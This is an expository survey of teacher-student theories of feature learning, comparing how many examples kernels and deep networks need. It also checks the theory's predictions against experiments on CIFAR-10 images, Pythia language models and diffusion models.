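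The main example has g = tanh, an S-shaped function, with r = √d and P the sum of the Hermite polynomials of degrees two and three. A kernel method works in all d dimensions and needs about d² examples for the quadratic part of the teacher and d³ for the cubic part. A two-layer student can find the hidden subspace from about dr = d^1.5 examples. Its second layer is then a fixed-feature method in r dimensions, which needs r³ = d^1.5 examples to fit everything up to degree three. The next part of the teacher comes from the curvature of tanh and has degree six in the z_j, so fitting it takes r⁶ = d³ examples.

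A three-layer student also starts by finding the subspace. Its second layer can then learn q, which takes r³ examples because q is a cubic polynomial in r variables. The last layer fits tanh as a function of the single number q, and almost any growing number of examples is enough for this. At d = 10,000 and r = 100, ignoring constants, the three methods compare as follows.

| Learner | Quadratic part | Cubic part | Degree-six part |
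|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | 10⁸ | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |
| Two-layer student | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| Three-layer student | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |

In general, the three-layer student needs about dr + r^k examples, where k is the degree of the inner polynomial P. The complexity of g no longer affects the power of d.

Dandi and colleagues prove this for a network trained one layer at a time. The first layer takes several steps on fresh batches, the second takes one large step, and ridge regression fits the third. The second layer's step also uses preconditioning, without which the number of examples would rise from r^k to r^(2k). The theorem assumes that g has information exponent 1 and P has information exponent 2, along with some technical conditions on g and the activation. For teachers with more levels, they expect the same reduction at each level, but prove only that a layer can find a single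 new feature when the layer below it is already perfect.

Their simulations used ordinary mini-batch gradient descent on the tanh teacher. The three-layer student's test error began to fall at around n = d^1.5 and dropped below the lowest error the theory allows for a two-layer student at that stage. Training all the layers together worked about as well as training them in turn. In both cases, the first layer's overlap with the hidden directions and the second layer's correlation with q rose at around the same n. The dimension was too low for a sharp threshold, so these runs are better evidence for the order of events than for the exact exponent.

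### A selection rule for each layer

These teachers have hidden features that the researcher chose. For real data no one knows the features, and a theory has to predict which ones a layer will learn from the data alone. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose such a rule. Let u(x) be the output of the layers built so far, starting with u(x) = x, and subtract the average from the labels. Each new layer then takes four steps:

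1. Average the matrix y u(x)u(x)ᵀ over the training examples.
2. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, along with the direction of the average of y u(x).
3. Project u(x) onto these directions and discard the rest.
4. Pass the projections through a wide layer of random neurons, whose outputs become the next u(x).

A linear fit on the last layer's output predicts the label. The first layer's matrix is the one whose leading eigenvector revealed w* when y = z².

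The rule approximates gradient descent from very small weights. As in the proof by Zhang and colleagues for two-layer networks, repeated steps amplify the leading eigenvectors of a label-weighted matrix, which here is the matrix from step 1. The activation's linear part also pushes every neuron along the average of y u. Each neuron multiplies the matrix by its own random factor, which can have either sign, so eigenvectors with large negative eigenvalues are amplified too. For the layers to learn one after another, each must start with much smaller weights than the layer before it.

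Among features φ of equal size, the rule selects those for which the average of y φ(x)² is furthest from zero. A feature's size is the norm of the weights that produce it from the current representation, so the rule favours features that are simple to compute from what the network has already learned. The network can find a feature once the average of y φ(x)² is further from zero than its sampling error, which falls like 1/√n with the number of training examples n and grows with the effective number of dimensions left to search.

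Depth helps if each level of the teacher shows up in such low-degree averages once the network has learned the level below. Dandi and colleagues check this on a teacher with √d hidden features, each a quadratic polynomial of the input. The label is the tanh of a quadratic function of these features. A fixed kernel needs at least d⁴ examples to do better than guessing, while the layer-by-layer rule needs slightly more than d^2.5. At d = 100, d⁴ is 10⁸ and d^2.5 is 10⁵. In simulations with d between 80 and 140, the error fell and the first layer's overlap with the true features rose at about the predicted scale.

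### Tests on photographs

Dandi and colleagues then applied the rule to CIFAR-10 to tell animals from vehicles. In fully connected networks, it had a lower test error than ridge regression or three layers of random features. Keeping more features didn't always help. The best number to keep stayed the same or increased as the training set grew, as expected if weak features can be distinguished from noise only with enough data.

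They also compared individual eigenvectors from small samples with reference eigenvectors from 60,000 images. The overlaps rose sharply near the predicted sample sizes. Since CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, the overlaps had to reach 1 eventually, so only the sample sizes at which they rose count as evidence. The experiment tests the theory's prediction for the rule itself, not for a network trained by gradient descent.

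With few training images, or early in training, the rule did as well as gradient descent or better, but gradient descent overtook it with longer training on more data. In a four-layer network trained one layer at a time, each layer's main directions moved towards those the rule predicted for it, while the layers already trained hardly changed. This clear step-by-step pattern disappeared when all the layers were trained together.

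For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, the rule averages its matrix over positions as well as examples. The first layer's leading filters responded to colour, local contrast and edges, much like those learned by gradient descent. In deeper layers, a feature that had responded to edges in general became more selective for particular arrangements of edges. The rule produced these features without backpropagation, which computes gradients through all the layers of a network.

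Dandi and colleagues don't propose the rule as a competitive training method. It uses only averages of degree one and two, so it can't find features that appear only in higher-degree averages. It also passes through the layers once, so later layers can't correct earlier ones.

### Training every layer at once

Nearly all proofs about deep students with non-linear activations assume that the layers are trained one at a time. When all the layers are trained together, the later ones have to learn from features that are still changing. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Bruna, 2026) proves a result for simultaneous training by assuming that the input has an image-like structure.

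The input is d = b^K numbers, split into blocks of b. The first layer of the teacher projects every block onto the same hidden direction and applies a non-linear function, which produces one number per block. The second layer groups these numbers into new blocks of b and does the same with another hidden direction. After K layers one number is left, which is the label. The student has the same form and uses the same non-linear function, so it has to learn K directions of b numbers each.

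Near a random start, each layer's overlap grows at a rate roughly proportional to the product of the overlaps in all the other layers. Each overlap starts at about 1/√b, so every layer learns slowly until the others have learned something. The growth rate is the same as for a single direction in b dimensions with information exponent K. One-pass SGD therefore needs the same number of examples, about b^(K−1) up to logarithmic factors. For b = 32 and K = 4, the input has about a million coordinates and SGD needs on the order of 33,000 examples, while a spectral method needs only about b², or 1,000.

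The theorem requires the starting overlaps to have suitable signs and sizes, which happens with a probability that doesn't shrink as b grows. The non-linear function must have a linear part, and the hidden directions must be spread over many coordinates. The proof also uses the correlation loss. With the squared loss and more than two layers, the student's average squared output adds a term to the gradient that is much larger than the signal at the start of training. A similar term stopped ReLU neurons from learning when the inputs had uneven variances.

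Under further conditions, Bruna shows that two-layer networks can't approximate this teacher efficiently. The number of neurons they need is a power of b, with an exponent that grows without limit as the allowed error shrinks. Depth is therefore necessary here, and SGD on all layers can make use of it. But the student has only one direction per layer, so the proof avoids the competition between neurons that causes long plateaus in wider networks.

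### Learning a new direction from a prompt

A transformer can learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. The prompt contains N labelled examples and a new input, and the model has to predict the new input's label. Its attention layers make this possible by combining information from the examples according to how they relate to the new input.

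*Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) trains a simplified transformer on many single-index tasks. Each task has its own polynomial link function and its own direction w*, but all the directions lie in one r-dimensional subspace. Once the model has learned this subspace in pretraining, the number of examples it needs in the prompt depends on r and the degree of the link function but not on d, whereas a method that sees only the prompt needs at least order d examples.

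In their model, a layer of ReLU neurons processes every input before a single attention layer. One gradient step on the pretraining tasks turns these neurons towards the shared subspace, as in a two-layer student. The attention layer can then compute

Σ_k c_k p_k(x), with c_k = (1/N) Σ_i y_i p_k(x_i),

where the p_k are products of Hermite polynomials in the r hidden projections. Each c_k estimates from the prompt how much of p_k the current task contains. For r = 8 and degrees two to four, there are 486 such polynomials, whatever d is.

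The number of tasks needed for pretraining still grows as a power of the dimension d, and that power depends on the information exponent. The guarantee for the prompt is also very loose, since it requires more than r^(4P) examples for link functions of degree P, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ when r = 8 and P = 4. The guarantee is useful because it shows that the number of examples needed in the prompt does not depend on d.

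Experiments suggest that far fewer examples are enough. Oko and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model with 22 million parameters on such tasks. With r = 8, its error curves for d = 16, 32 and 64 almost coincided, but when r increased from 2 to 8 at a fixed d, the model needed longer prompts. In another test with r = 8, the transformer needed fewer examples than kernel regression or a two-layer network trained on the prompt alone, and both got worse as d increased.

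The attention layer in the proof uses a fixed set of polynomials, so it resembles a kernel method in r dimensions. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) improves on this by fine-tuning the neurons on each prompt. The required prompt length is then a power of r that depends on the generative exponent instead of the degree, though the model no longer learns purely in context. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) finds that Mamba, a sequence model without attention, can learn features from the prompt while its weights stay fixed. It also cites a 2025 result that non-linear transformers can do this with fewer examples than the linear attention of Oko and colleagues.

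### Before or after attention

Where the non-linearity sits also affects how long the prompt must be. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two models with one layer of linear attention. One applies fixed polynomial features to the inputs before attention, and the other applies attention to the raw inputs and then passes the result through a learned function of one variable. All tasks share one link function, which has a linear part, but their directions can point anywhere in d dimensions.

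With enough pretraining on enough tasks, attention on the raw inputs averages y_i x_i over the prompt and takes the scalar product with the new input. The average points partly along w*, and its squared overlap with w* is

ρ² = α₁²/(α₁² + d/N),

where α₁ is the link function's linear Hermite coefficient. The learned function after attention then makes the best use of this estimate. If the labels have variance 1, the error is 1 − Σ α_k² ρ^(2k), so all degrees improve together once N is of order d. With fixed features before attention, the degree-k part needs a prompt of order d^k.

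For a teacher with 75% of its variance in the linear part and 25% in the quadratic part, the formulas give an error of 0.14 for the learned function and 0.34 for the fixed features when N = 10d and d is large. The error for the fixed features can't fall below 0.25 until N approaches d².

Fixed features did better in one experiment, but only on tasks seen in pretraining. Gu and colleagues pretrained both models on just 24 tasks, with d = 32, and tested them on new prompts from those tasks and from new ones. After 1.2 million pretraining prompts, the fixed-feature model had the lower error on the familiar tasks (0.037 against 0.046) but a much higher error on new tasks (0.657 against 0.354). Its attention layer has about 300 times as many weights, which let it fit the 24 directions more closely.

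Pretraining also tunes the learned function to prompts of one length, so much longer prompts can make its predictions worse even though they contain more information. The prompt-length formulas are rigorous in the limit of unlimited pretraining. The predictions for finite pretraining come from a non-rigorous method in statistical physics, but they matched the experiments. Gu and colleagues train attention first, then the function that follows it. They leave open whether the advantage persists when both train together, with the softmax attention that real transformers use, or in deeper models.

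## Which conclusions hold for realistic networks?

Nobody can measure a network's overlap with w* on photographs or text, because nobody knows w* for such data or whether it exists. Tests on real data therefore have to check predictions of the theory that don't require knowing the teacher. Several of these predictions have held in networks much deeper than most of the theory covers. Others have failed, which helps to show where the theory applies.

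### Do the weights turn towards the directions that matter?

The most extensive tests of feature learning use a matrix called the average gradient outer product. Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of a function f with respect to its input, which points in the input direction in which the output rises fastest. The matrix is

G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ.

For a unit vector v, vᵀGv is the average squared slope of f along v, so G is large in directions where f changes steeply. For the teacher y = z², the gradient is 2z w*, and averaging 4z² w*w*ᵀ over all inputs gives G = 4w*w*ᵀ. The only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is w*. For any multi-index teacher, G is zero outside the hidden subspace.

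On real data the teacher's gradient is unknown, but researchers can compute the gradient of a trained network. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that the first-layer weights of a trained network satisfy

WᵀW ∝ G,

where the rows of W are the weight vectors w_j. They propose the same relation for deeper layers, with gradients taken with respect to each layer's own input. The left side describes which input directions the neurons respond to, and the right side describes which directions the output depends on.

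They tested this on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, using networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons. The median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. On four tasks with photographs of faces from CelebA, such as recognising a smile or a necktie, the first-layer correlation ranged from 0.970 to 0.998. A later version in *Science*, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, adds evidence from convolutional networks and transformer language models.

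Part of this agreement is automatic. If we write the network as f(x) = h(Wx), the chain rule gives ∇f = Wᵀ∇h, and therefore

G = WᵀKW,

where K is the average of ∇h∇hᵀ. So G is always zero outside the span of the weight vectors, whatever the network has learned. The proposed relation says, in addition, that K leaves the relative sizes of the directions roughly unchanged. In a two-layer linear network that starts from tiny weights, this isn't quite true. Gradient flow keeps K equal to WWᵀ, so G is (WᵀW)², and the weights match the square root of G instead. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) adopts this square-root version for networks with one hidden layer that learn modular arithmetic. Both versions have the same eigenvectors, and Simon and colleagues, who call the relation "heuristic and inexact", single out the leading eigenvectors as something it often predicts very accurately.

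The theoretical explanation is still partial. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove the relation only for certain networks trained one layer at a time. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole, 2024) derives the alignment early in training, in specific high-dimensional settings. The 121-task experiment started the first layer near zero, which favours feature learning, and the correlation was lower with larger starting weights.

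Experiments that altered the images provide stronger evidence. One network recognised lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, but the matrix G highlighted the eyes. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points when Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave every face in the test set the same lips, but by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance, when they replaced the eyes instead. In another experiment, they kept only the 2% of input values (553 of 27,648) with the largest entries on the diagonal of WᵀW. New networks trained on just those values were generally more accurate. These labels evidently depend on a small part of the input, although a function of 553 values can still depend on hundreds of directions.

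They also compared a network that trained all its layers to recognise glasses with one whose first layer stayed frozen. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the fully trained network had a much lower test error. This agrees with the theory that feature learning helps, though it doesn't test how the advantage grows with d.

### Finding the subspace before predicting well

Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, show how many examples it takes for G to reveal the hidden subspace in kernel ridge regression on inputs of random signs. Their result concerns the gradient of the fitted predictor, which can be informative with far fewer examples than good predictions require.

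The target y = h₁(z) + h₄(z) has variance 2, with 1 from each term. With more than d but fewer than d² examples, the kernel method learns only the linear term. Its output is then approximately z, so its gradient is approximately w* and G is close to w*w*ᵀ. G therefore identifies the direction w*, even though the test error is still about 1. Learning the degree-four term with the same kernel would take about d⁴ examples.

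In general, if the parts of the teacher up to degree p involve every hidden direction, slightly more than d^p examples are enough for the r leading eigenvectors of G to recover the subspace. The theorem assumes a polynomial teacher with fixed r and degree, and hidden directions that are spread over enough coordinates. Experiments at d = 100 suggest that the last condition is stricter than necessary.

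Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced the recursive feature machine, which fits a kernel method, stretches the inputs along the directions in G, and then fits again. Zhu and colleagues prove that the first update amplifies the hidden directions relative to the rest. In their simulations, further rounds improved both the predictions and the estimate of the subspace, but how much the second fit improves on the first is still a conjecture.

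The theorem shows that a kernel method's G can identify the hidden subspace, even though the method has no weights that turn toward it. Meaningful directions in a neural network's G are therefore evidence of feature learning only if the weights match them. The theorem doesn't explain how gradient descent learns from so few examples. For y = z² at d = 1,000, the theorem requires more than a million examples, while one-pass SGD needs roughly 7,000.

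### Where a Gaussian formula matched real learning curves

Test error can be measured on any dataset, so a formula that predicts it is easier to check than a claim about hidden directions. In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) study a student that trains only its last layer. A fixed map turns each image into features, and this map can be random, hand-designed or taken from a trained network. Loureiro and colleagues replace the features with Gaussian variables with the same covariances, and derive exact training and test errors in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion.

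For ridge regression, the formula needs only the covariance matrix of the features, the average of each feature times the label, and the average squared label. These were estimated from all 70,000 images of a dataset, and students were then trained on smaller samples. For telling odd from even MNIST digits, the formula matched the measured errors with raw pixels, random features and hand-designed image filters. It also predicted the height and position of the peak in test error that appears when the student has just enough features to fit every label.

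The formula also worked for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, with features taken from a three-layer network at different stages of training. During training, the network's 2,352 features became concentrated in about 380 dimensions, which suggests that the network had found a simpler description of the images.

The same approach failed in three other cases:

- For the ridge students, the formula gave the wrong share of misclassified images, even where it gave the right squared error.
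- It failed for logistic regression on real CIFAR-10 images, where the task was to tell animals from other objects.
- When the training sample approached the full dataset, the real error stayed above the prediction.

The first two failures are consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that a Gaussian substitute can give inaccurate predictions unless both the training loss and the test loss are squared. Classification error depends on the whole distribution of the student's outputs, and on real CIFAR-10 images the tails of that distribution weren't Gaussian. The third failure occurs because the formula assumes a teacher that the student could reproduce exactly given enough data, and real labels don't come from such a teacher.

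Logistic regression did follow the formula on artificial CIFAR-like images. A generative network produced each image from 100 Gaussian numbers, and another network labelled it. Because both the images and the labels were artificial, this result doesn't show whether the images or the labels cause the departure from the formula on real data.

We learn little about hidden structure even when the theory's predictions match experiments. Loureiro and colleagues prove that every linear teacher that reproduces the labels leads to the same prediction for ridge regression, so the match on MNIST would be just as good if the labels depended on hundreds of directions instead of three. The students in these experiments also used fixed features, so the agreement supports the Gaussian approximation in that case but does not test the theory of feature learning.

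### Simple structure first

With Gaussian inputs, a student usually learns the low-degree parts of the teacher before the high-degree ones. Real images have no Hermite expansion, but class statistics can be used instead. If the labels +1 and −1 are equally common, E[yx] is half the difference between the average inputs of the two classes, and E[yxxᵀ] is half the difference between their second moments. In a single-index model with such labels, an information exponent of 1 means the class averages differ, and an exponent of 2 means the averages agree but the second moments don't.

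Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, conjecture that networks generally exploit lower-order statistics before higher-order ones. They first show this ordering in a single neuron that separates two rectangular clouds of points. Its weight vector turns towards the difference between the class averages, then adjusts for the covariances, and finally for fourth-order statistics. The decision boundary is a straight line throughout, so the neuron comes to rely on more complex statistics without computing a more complex function.

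To test the idea on a deep network, they trained a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 dataset and on three imitations of that dataset. In every case, they measured accuracy on real test images.

| Training images | What they share with the real classes | Steps before accuracy falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian distribution per class | Averages and covariances | about 50 |
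| One generative network per class | The same, plus some higher-order structure | about 1,000 |
| Samples from a large diffusion model | Most visible structure | about 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, the network learned as much from images with no structure beyond averages and covariances as it did from real photographs. At 128 images per step, that is about an eighth of one pass through the data. Refinetti and colleagues found the same order of learning in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a ResNet18 pretrained to classify a much larger set of images.

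Under the simplest explanation, the accuracies should diverge soon after a network becomes sensitive to third-order statistics, because the generative networks reproduce those statistics slightly inaccurately. The accuracies stayed close for much longer, so only part of the higher-order structure seems to matter at that stage.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They edited the images of one class, such as birds, so that their average and covariance matched those of another, such as trucks. A network that relies only on these statistics should classify the edited birds as trucks. After about 1,000 training steps, one convolutional network assigned more than 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 images to the target class, compared with 10% for random guessing.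 Later in training, accuracy on such images often fell below the level of random guessing, because the networks had come to rely on other structure. Model size made little difference.

For text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words), pairs of tokens and longer sequences. Belrose and colleagues prove that these frequencies are exactly the moments of the text when each token is written as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. They then tested versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, saved during training. The models' loss reached its first minimum earlier on random text that matched only the single-token frequencies of real text than on random text that matched the pair frequencies. Both minima came within the first few hundred training steps. The loss on these texts then rose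 until about step 1,000, as the models' predictions came to rely on structure that the texts lacked.

In the larger models, the loss later fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, which by then allowed the models to infer the statistics of an unusual text from its earlier tokens. The teacher-student account of learning order does not predict this second fall.

Other work on language models is consistent with this. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) lists eleven studies that found that language models' probabilities are highly correlated with the frequencies of short token sequences, especially early in training.

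### Learning before memorising

Montanari and Urbani calculated that a wide two-layer network learns its teacher early and fits the noise in its training data much later. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, provide the closest large-scale test. During training, researchers add noise to each image and the network learns to predict that noise. A network that predicted it perfectly across the training set would generate only copies of those images, so its designers must keep it from reaching the lowest training loss.

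Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained such networks on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was, on average, less than a third as far away as the second nearest. A network with 4 million parameters produced good faces after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. It began to copy after about 300 steps per training image:

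| Training images | Good faces from step | Copying from step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 8,192 | 100,000 | 2,500,000 |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9,800,000 |

The last column uses the figure of 300 steps per image. With the largest training set, training and test loss were still close after 11 million steps. The delay remained proportional to n when every step used the whole training set, so it isn't simply due to each image coming up less often.

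The time to reach each stage was inversely proportional to the network's width, so the ratio between the two times depended only on the number of images. Montanari and Urbani found that larger networks overfit later, but they increased the number of examples along with the width. Their growth estimate can also be applied at fixed width. The second-layer weights must reach about √(n/d) to fit the noise, and noise makes them grow at most about √(d/n) times as fast as a learnable signal would. Fitting the noise therefore takes at least about n/d times as long as learning the teacher, which agrees with the proportionality to n.

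The mechanism may still be different, because Bonnaire and colleagues explain their results with a model with fixed random features, in which no neuron has to learn a hidden direction. The time this model takes to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to an eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix. It quickly learns the smooth structure that all training sets share, and slowly learns the fine details of one particular training set.

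Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with models of 3 to 201 million parameters. Larger datasets again delayed memorisation, and larger models memorised sooner. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that the delay is proportional to the size of the training set in a diffusion model that generates text. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) finds that strong differences between classes in the data can also shorten the window.

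In ordinary language models, which predict the next token, memorisation and generalisation seem by contrast to develop in parallel, with no long interval between them. The evidence comes from *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), which concludes that most of the machinery for memorising text forms early, around the first 10,000 steps, partly in an attention head in the first layer. Later training mainly refines and maintains existing memories.

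Early stopping can't be relied on to prevent a language model from memorising its training text, because the model can memorise particular passages while its average loss on new text keeps falling. This doesn't refute Montanari and Urbani's calculation, which concerns label noise and many passes over one dataset, whereas language models typically see most of their text only a few times.

### What the models leave out

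Most of the proofs keep the number of hidden directions, r, fixed and small while the input dimension, d, grows. A language model has to choose the next token from tens of thousands, given a long context, and its labels may depend on very many directions. The advantage over fixed features shrinks as r grows. At r = √d, fitting the link function still takes only about the square root of the number of examples a kernel method needs, but at r = d there is no smaller subspace to find. Teachers with many directions of unequal strength are more realistic, but the results for them depend on the strengths the researcher chooses.

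Many proofs also assume that layers are trained one at a time, while practitioners train all layers together. The difference doesn't always matter. The relation between first-layer weights and G was proved for layer-by-layer training, but it also held in networks whose layers were trained together. But the orderly progress from layer to layer that neural low-degree filtering predicts was visible only when Dandi and colleagues trained the layers in turn.

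Practitioners also usually train language models with Adam or similar optimisers rather than plain SGD. These optimisers adjust the step size for each weight separately. The order in which networks learn seems to hold despite this change, since Belrose and colleagues found it both with a variant of Adam and with SGD with momentum. The sample counts may depend more on the optimiser, because Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound relies on SGD adding up multiples of the inputs, and Adam's separate step sizes break that structure.

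Even a correct exponent wouldn't be enough to predict how many examples a real network needs, because the constants are unknown and can be large, as in the twelvefold difference between Montanari and Wang's neuron and the spectral method.

With real data, it isn't clear which number to use for d. For CIFAR-10, it could be the 3,072 pixel values or the estimated 35 underlying dimensions. Learning a teacher that requires d² examples would take 9.4 million images with the first number and 1,225 with the second. The training set has 50,000, which is far too few in the first case and more than enough in the second. Simon and colleagues write that no existing framework robustly predicts the exponents of real scaling laws from the data and the architecture.

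### Two ways to read the evidence

| Conclusion | Evidence in the model | Evidence in realistic networks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights turn towards the directions that matter | Proofs and simulations with a known subspace | Weights match G in many networks, and replacing the highlighted pixels destroys accuracy | Holds, but the number of directions is unknown |
| Learning features saves examples | Different powers of d for networks and kernels | Lower test error than with a frozen first layer | Holds in direction, exponents untested |
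| A Gaussian formula predicts learning curves | Exact for Gaussian features | Works for ridge regression, fails for classification error | Holds for squared loss and fixed features |
| Simple structure comes first | Low Hermite degrees come first | Image classifiers and Pythia models | Holds widely |
| Overfitting comes much later than learning | Delay grows with width and data together | Delay proportional to n in diffusion models, parallel development in language models | Depends on the kind of model |
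| Delayed generalisation comes from lazy early training | Larger output scale lengthens the delay | Smaller output scale removed it in a small transformer | Supported on one kind of task |
| Many small steps add up to a power law | Proofs for chosen strengths | No comparison of exponents with language models | Open |
| The information exponent sets the number of examples | Matching upper and lower bounds for one-pass SGD | None, and structured inputs change the count | Unlikely to transfer as a number |

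One possible reading, which fits most rows of the table, is that the mechanisms carry over to realistic networks but the exponents don't. The reasons a network learns averages before covariances, or shared structure before individual details, don't depend on the inputs being exactly Gaussian. But the powers of d change once some input directions stand out.

The agreement between these models and real networks may be selective. The researchers usually knew how real networks behave before modelling that behaviour, and they could choose what to compare. Ridge regression matches the Gaussian formula, but the classification error of the same students doesn't. The relation between weights and G holds best when the starting weights are small, and it sometimes requires a square root.

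Before their main experiment, Marion and Wu sketched the curves they expected from the existing theory of diffusion models. They expected the distance between generated and real images to fall until memorisation began and then to rise. Instead it fell, rose and fell again for both the training and test images, and they have no explanation. They didn't see this pattern in similar experiments on a different set of images.

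The sceptics are also right that several theories predict the same behaviour. Deep linear networks and kernel methods both learn strong components before weak ones, and neither has to search for a hidden direction. A ResNet does learn simple patterns first, but this isn't specific evidence for the teacher-student account. The evidence for feature learning is stronger, because a network with fixed features can't reproduce the change in the weights.

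Labelling real photographs with a known multi-index teacher would give a sharper test, because the inputs would be realistic and researchers could still measure the student's overlap with the teacher. If the first reading is right, teachers with a higher information exponent should take longer to learn on photographs too, even if the number of examples needed grows as a different power of d.
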